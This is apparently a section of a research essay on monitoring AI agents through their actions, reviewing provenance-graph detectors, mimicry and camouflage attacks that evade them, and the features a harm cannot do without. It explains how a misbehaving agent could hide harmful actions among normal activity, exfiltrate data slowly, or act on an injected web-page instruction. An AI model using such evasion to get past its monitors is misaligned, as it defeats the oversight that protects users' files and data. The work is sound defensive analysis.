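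The right policy also varies between organisations. Taneja and Weber searched a public registry of agent skills and found 705 that every scanner had rated clean but that told the agent to download and run a script in a single step. Most were probably ordinary software installers, and one publisher accounted for 506 of them. Many organisations forbid this step whoever the publisher is, while a small start-up might allow it. Taneja and Weber sell a product that enforces such choices, but they are right to distinguish whether a skill is malicious, which depends on the skill, from whether an agent may follow it on a particular machine, which depends on the machine's owner.

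When the policy doesn't settle the matter, the monitor can ask the user. An agent might ask for permission to "clear temporary files". A monitor with a record of the trial run could instead ask whether to delete the folder of scanned family papers, and list the files inside. The user would then be answering a question about the effect rather than about the agent's description of it. This would help only if such questions were rare enough for people to read them, since users of Claude Code approve nearly all the prompts they see.

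## Does watching behaviour instead of text remove the problem?

Tether needs someone to specify in advance which files and addresses to protect. Where nobody has done so, a detector can learn from past records what normal activity on a machine looks like and flag departures from it, without using the agent's descriptions. But an agent chooses much of its behaviour as freely as its words, so it can make harmful activity look normal by surrounding it with enough normal activity, even when every record is true.

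This is mimicry, which needs no falsified records. Let $H$ be the set of all the ways to cause a particular harm, and $N$ the set of behaviours that the detector accepts as normal. Mimicry is possible exactly when the two overlap:

$$H\cap N\neq\varnothing$$

A designer can shrink $N$, but the detector will then flag more harmless work. The alternative is to use different features, which helps only if harmful and harmless behaviour differ in something the detector can observe.

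### From sequences of calls to graphs

An influential early design by Forrest and colleagues, included in Heinzl and Nissl's survey, treated a running program as normal if every short sequence of system calls it made had appeared during training. If the sequences are three calls long, a program that opens, reads, writes and closes a file produces two of them, open–read–write and read–write–close. The program passes if both appeared in training.

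This design ignores the agent's labels and comments, but it also ignores what the calls act on. Deleting a folder of temporary files and deleting the family papers can produce the same sequence of calls, because only the paths differ. The detector would then accept both, even if the agent deleted the papers by mistake.

Wagner and Soto's *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002) introduced the idea of a mimicry attack and a framework for judging how well a detector resists one. They used it to defeat one published detector and confirmed the result with an attack on a working implementation. Other researchers have built detectors that also use the arguments of each call, longer stretches of a program's execution, or models derived from the program's code. These additions make $N$ smaller. For example, a detector that uses arguments could distinguish the two folders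 if the training records showed which folders the program usually deletes.

Many recent detectors use a *provenance graph*, which links events through the programs, files and network connections involved. Suppose a script reads the family papers, passes their contents to an upload program, and the upload program sends them to an outside address. The graph has an arrow for each step:

$$\text{papers}\to\text{script}\to\text{upload program}\to\text{outside address}$$

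Neither program accessed both the papers and the outside address, so a detector that examined each program separately could miss the connection. The graph keeps that connection however much time passes between the steps.

Goyal, Han and colleagues, in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023), tested whether this extra history had solved the problem and found that it had not. According to Heinzl and Nissl, the team's mimicry attacks evaded every graph-based detector tested, without changing what the attacks achieved. Yan, An and colleagues, in *ProvAgent* (2026), name StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector among the systems that proved highly vulnerable. Goyal, Han and colleagues attribute the result to systematic design choices, which would explain why every detector tested failed.

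One of those choices is probably compression. A graph can contain millions of events, so a detector has to summarise large parts of it in a short list of numbers. If a few harmful events share a summary with many normal ones, the normal events can dominate it. Because the detector's verdict depends on the summary, it can miss the path from the papers to the outside address even though the graph contains it.

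Making the detector stricter causes more false alarms. In *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reran several detectors on a recording with about 700,000 harmless entities (programs, files and connections). MAGIC wrongly flagged about 97,000 of them, and NodLink about 258,000. Both tended to treat anything new as suspicious, including files with unfamiliar paths. A coding agent routinely writes new scripts and installs new packages, so such a detector would probably do even worse on its sessions.

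Intruders also often use programs already on the machine, such as PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool, so their activity closely resembles an administrator's. A coding agent uses such programs all the time, so its use of a standard tool is weak evidence about whether an action was harmful.

### Three recent defences

The tests of all three defences used CADETS-E3 or data that match it. CADETS-E3 is a recording of activity on a FreeBSD computer during a 2018 exercise by DARPA, the US defence research agency. A team of testers attacked the computer on three days while it was doing ordinary work.

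ProvAgent compares what an entity does with what its identity would lead one to expect. A program's identity is its name, a file's is its file name, and a network connection's is its port number, which usually indicates the type of service. From harmless records, ProvAgent learns a typical behaviour $\mu_c$ for each identity $c$, and a radius $R_c$ that takes in at least 98% of the harmless examples. Let $v$ be the summary of an entity's behaviour and $\hat c$ its stated identity. The entity passes only if

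$$\|v-\mu_{\hat c}\|\le R_{\hat c}\quad\text{and}\quad \hat c=\arg\min_c\|v-\mu_c\|$$

To pass, a program's behaviour has to be close enough to the norm for its own identity, and closer to that norm than to any other. A web server that starts behaving like a file-search tool fails, even if that behaviour would be normal for the tool.

Yan and colleagues tested this with Goyal and colleagues' published code and report that detection remained stable, but they show the result only as a chart. Even without that code, this stage of ProvAgent had correctly flagged 19 malicious entities on CADETS-E3 and wrongly flagged 1,941 harmless ones, so about one alarm in a hundred was real. A team of AI agents then investigates the alarms. In one of the three attacks, the team raised the number of known signs found from 3 to all 7.

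Identity is a less reliable guide to an AI agent's work. An agent can choose the names of the scripts and files it creates, and a new name has no history to compare with. Much of its work also runs through a shell or a general-purpose language such as Python, whose normal behaviour can include almost anything. The investigating agents also read names and paths, so text written by the watched agent could influence them.

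ProvFusion, the detector that Yang, Xu and colleagues built, gives each entity three scores. They measure how unusual its name, path or command line is, how unusual its pattern of connections is, and how implausible its individual interactions are. Seven rules combine these scores in different ways, and ProvFusion flags an entity if at least four of the rules mark it as anomalous.

The researchers also reused Goyal and colleagues' code to add between 1,000 and 5,000 camouflage edges, extra connections meant to make an attack look normal. They don't name the recording, but the counts match CADETS-E3, where 68 entities were malicious. The table uses their ordinary CADETS-E3 result as the starting point.

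| Camouflage edges added | Malicious entities found (of 68) | False alarms | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 1 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 24 | 9 | 73% |
| 3,000 | 23 | 31 | 43% |
| 5,000 | 22 | 34 | 39% |

ProvFusion lost two of the 24 original malicious entities, according to Yang and colleagues' own counts, although they write that it still detected all of them and call the loss in performance modest. False alarms changed more, rising from 4% of all alarms to 61%. The Matthews correlation coefficient, an overall score where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, fell from 0.58 to 0.36.

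The result is still good for a detector under attack. Thirty-four false alarms are few among some 280,000 harmless entities, and an investigator could check them all. The researchers suggest that the camouflage itself was unusual enough to set off ProvFusion's extra alarms. If so, some of those alarms might lead an investigator to the attack. At least one entity from each attack still ranked above nearly all the harmless ones.

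Part of the explanation may be that ProvFusion's third score uses the most implausible of an entity's interactions, so a thousand plausible ones can't average it away. Monotonic detectors use maximums in a similar way, but ProvFusion lacks their guarantee because added connections can also change how plausible the model rates the existing ones. On CADETS-E3, this score alone found the same 24 malicious entities, and ProvFusion found none without it. The test is therefore stronger evidence about that one score than about the benefit of combining three.

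*MirGuard* (Sang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model on altered copies of each training graph, made by adding, removing or changing up to half of its parts. It excludes impossible changes, such as connecting a file directly to a network address with no program in between. The model learned to give altered copies of the same graph similar summaries.

When simulated attacks changed the graph's structure at a rate of 50%, MirGuard's F1 score fell from 98.9 to 88.7. Three older detectors, which had started between 94.9 and 97.2, fell to between 48.9 and 65.7. When the attacks changed both structure and features, MirGuard scored 87.2 and the others scored between 48.9 and 77.7. MirGuard's training method seems to matter, because three substitutes scored only 64 to 84 under a milder attack, compared with 96 for MirGuard.

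The high scores do not mean that MirGuard is far more accurate than ProvFusion. MAGIC scored 97.0 in Sang and colleagues' test without an attack, but close to zero in Yang and colleagues' test on a recording from the same exercise and system. The difference probably comes mostly from the labels, because Sang and colleagues counted 12,846 entities in the recording as abnormal, while Yang and colleagues counted 68 as malicious. A detector that flags a large area around an attack scores well with the broader labels but badly with the narrower ones.

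### Would these defences hold against an adversary who adapts?

None of the three tests answers this. ProvAgent and ProvFusion were tested against an attack designed for other detectors. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack targets detectors that judge whole sections of a graph, whereas theirs judges individual entities and interactions. They leave attacks designed for detectors like theirs to future work. In the *REPLICANT* experiments on Android malware, attacks prepared against one detector succeeded much less often against another unless the attacker could adapt to the new detector's verdicts.

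Yan and colleagues argue that added activity raises suspicion in ProvAgent when it is unusual for the program. An adversary that kept to the program's usual activity would not raise suspicion this way, and their test doesn't measure how often such an adversary could still do harm.

MirGuard has a different weakness because its simulated attacks made much the same kinds of changes as its training had, and never at a higher rate. *REPLICANT* showed that such a test can mislead, since retrained detectors resisted familiar additions but mostly failed against unfamiliar ones. Sang and colleagues also edited the graphs directly instead of running altered programs, so some graphs may describe activity that no working attack could produce. That would make the test harder than reality. They note that changes on this scale are difficult to carry out.

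Heinzl and Nissl compared fifteen families of methods for detecting and investigating intrusions. They gave none of them the top rating for resisting manipulation, which requires a stated guarantee against everything that a defined attacker could do. Several received partial credit for surviving particular tests. Small changes to commands can also evade many of the public, expert-written rules in Sigma, a widely used format for detection rules, according to an analysis cited in their survey.

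### Features that accompany harm and features it requires

All these detectors depend largely on features that usually *accompany* an attack, such as an unusual program or an odd pattern of connections. An adversary may be able to change these and still do the same damage. Other features are *required*, because the harm cannot happen without them. They are the counterpart in behaviour of a malicious file's conserved features. Formally, a yes/no feature $f$ is required for a harm if

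$$f(b)=1\quad\text{for every } b\in H$$

Yan and colleagues rely on a broad version of this idea. They assume that an attacker can imitate normal behaviour but still has to use the system's resources, which leaves traces. The table gives more specific examples.

| Harm | Features that may vary | Required feature | Harmless work with the same feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private files leak over the network | Program, timing, size of each transfer | Their contents reach an outside address | A cloud backup or an email attachment |
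| The user loses wanted files | Command, order of deletion | The files disappear | A clean-up the user asked for |
| A malicious program runs | Its name and folder, how it arrived | Its code starts running | Any software installation |
| Someone's work in a shared project vanishes | Command, stated reason | The shared copy changes | A correction the owner asked for |

If a type of harm requires a certain feature, a monitor that flags every action with that feature will catch every case of the harm, provided it can observe the feature reliably. This holds even if the agent surrounds the action with normal activity. But the monitor will also flag every harmless session that has the feature. Suppose one session in 10,000 leaks private files, and 20% of harmless sessions send some data to an outside address. A monitor that flagged every such transfer would catch every leak over the network, but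 only about one alarm in 2,000 would be real.

Combining required features reduces false alarms without causing misses. For private files to leak, a program must read them and data must then leave the machine. If only 1% of harmless sessions do both, about one alarm in a hundred is real. Requiring two matches usually makes a rule easier to evade, but this rule is no easier to evade because the leak can't happen without both.

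The monitor still has to connect the two events, which may be far apart. ProvFusion merges all the interactions between two entities into one and discards their order and timing. Yang and colleagues warn that it may therefore miss data leaving slowly among legitimate file accesses. A limit on the size of each transfer would not solve this, because data sent out slowly in small pieces can do the same harm.

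How the designer defines the harm also affects what counts as required. In one attack that King and colleagues studied, credentials ended up in a log. A monitor that watched only for data leaving the machine would detect nothing at that point, although someone who could read the log might later use the credentials.

### When legitimate work has the same effect

Observing a required feature isn't enough to tell whether an action was harmful. In one test case on an Android device, ProvFusion flagged six entities around a Firefox browser. The graph showed three instances of the browser reading files and then sending data. This matched DARPA's account, in which the attacker tried three times to steal data over an unstable connection. But a browser also reads a file and sends data whenever someone uploads a photograph.

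The record may not even show that the private data left. Heinzl and Nissl describe an attack in which an intruder steals a password or similar credential from one computer, uses it to log in to a second, and sends data out from there. The second computer's logs record the transfer and its size, but not whether it included data from the first computer. A path in a provenance graph has the same limitation, because it shows that information could have flowed along it, but not which information did.

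Suppose the monitor could establish that a script read the family papers and that their contents went through an upload program to a storage company's servers. This is what should happen if the user had asked for a backup. But the graph could have the same shape if a web page had contained an injected instruction to send the papers to a stranger. Even the outside address could be the same, because many customers use the same storage company. The two cases would differ in who owned the receiving account and whether the user had asked for the transfer.
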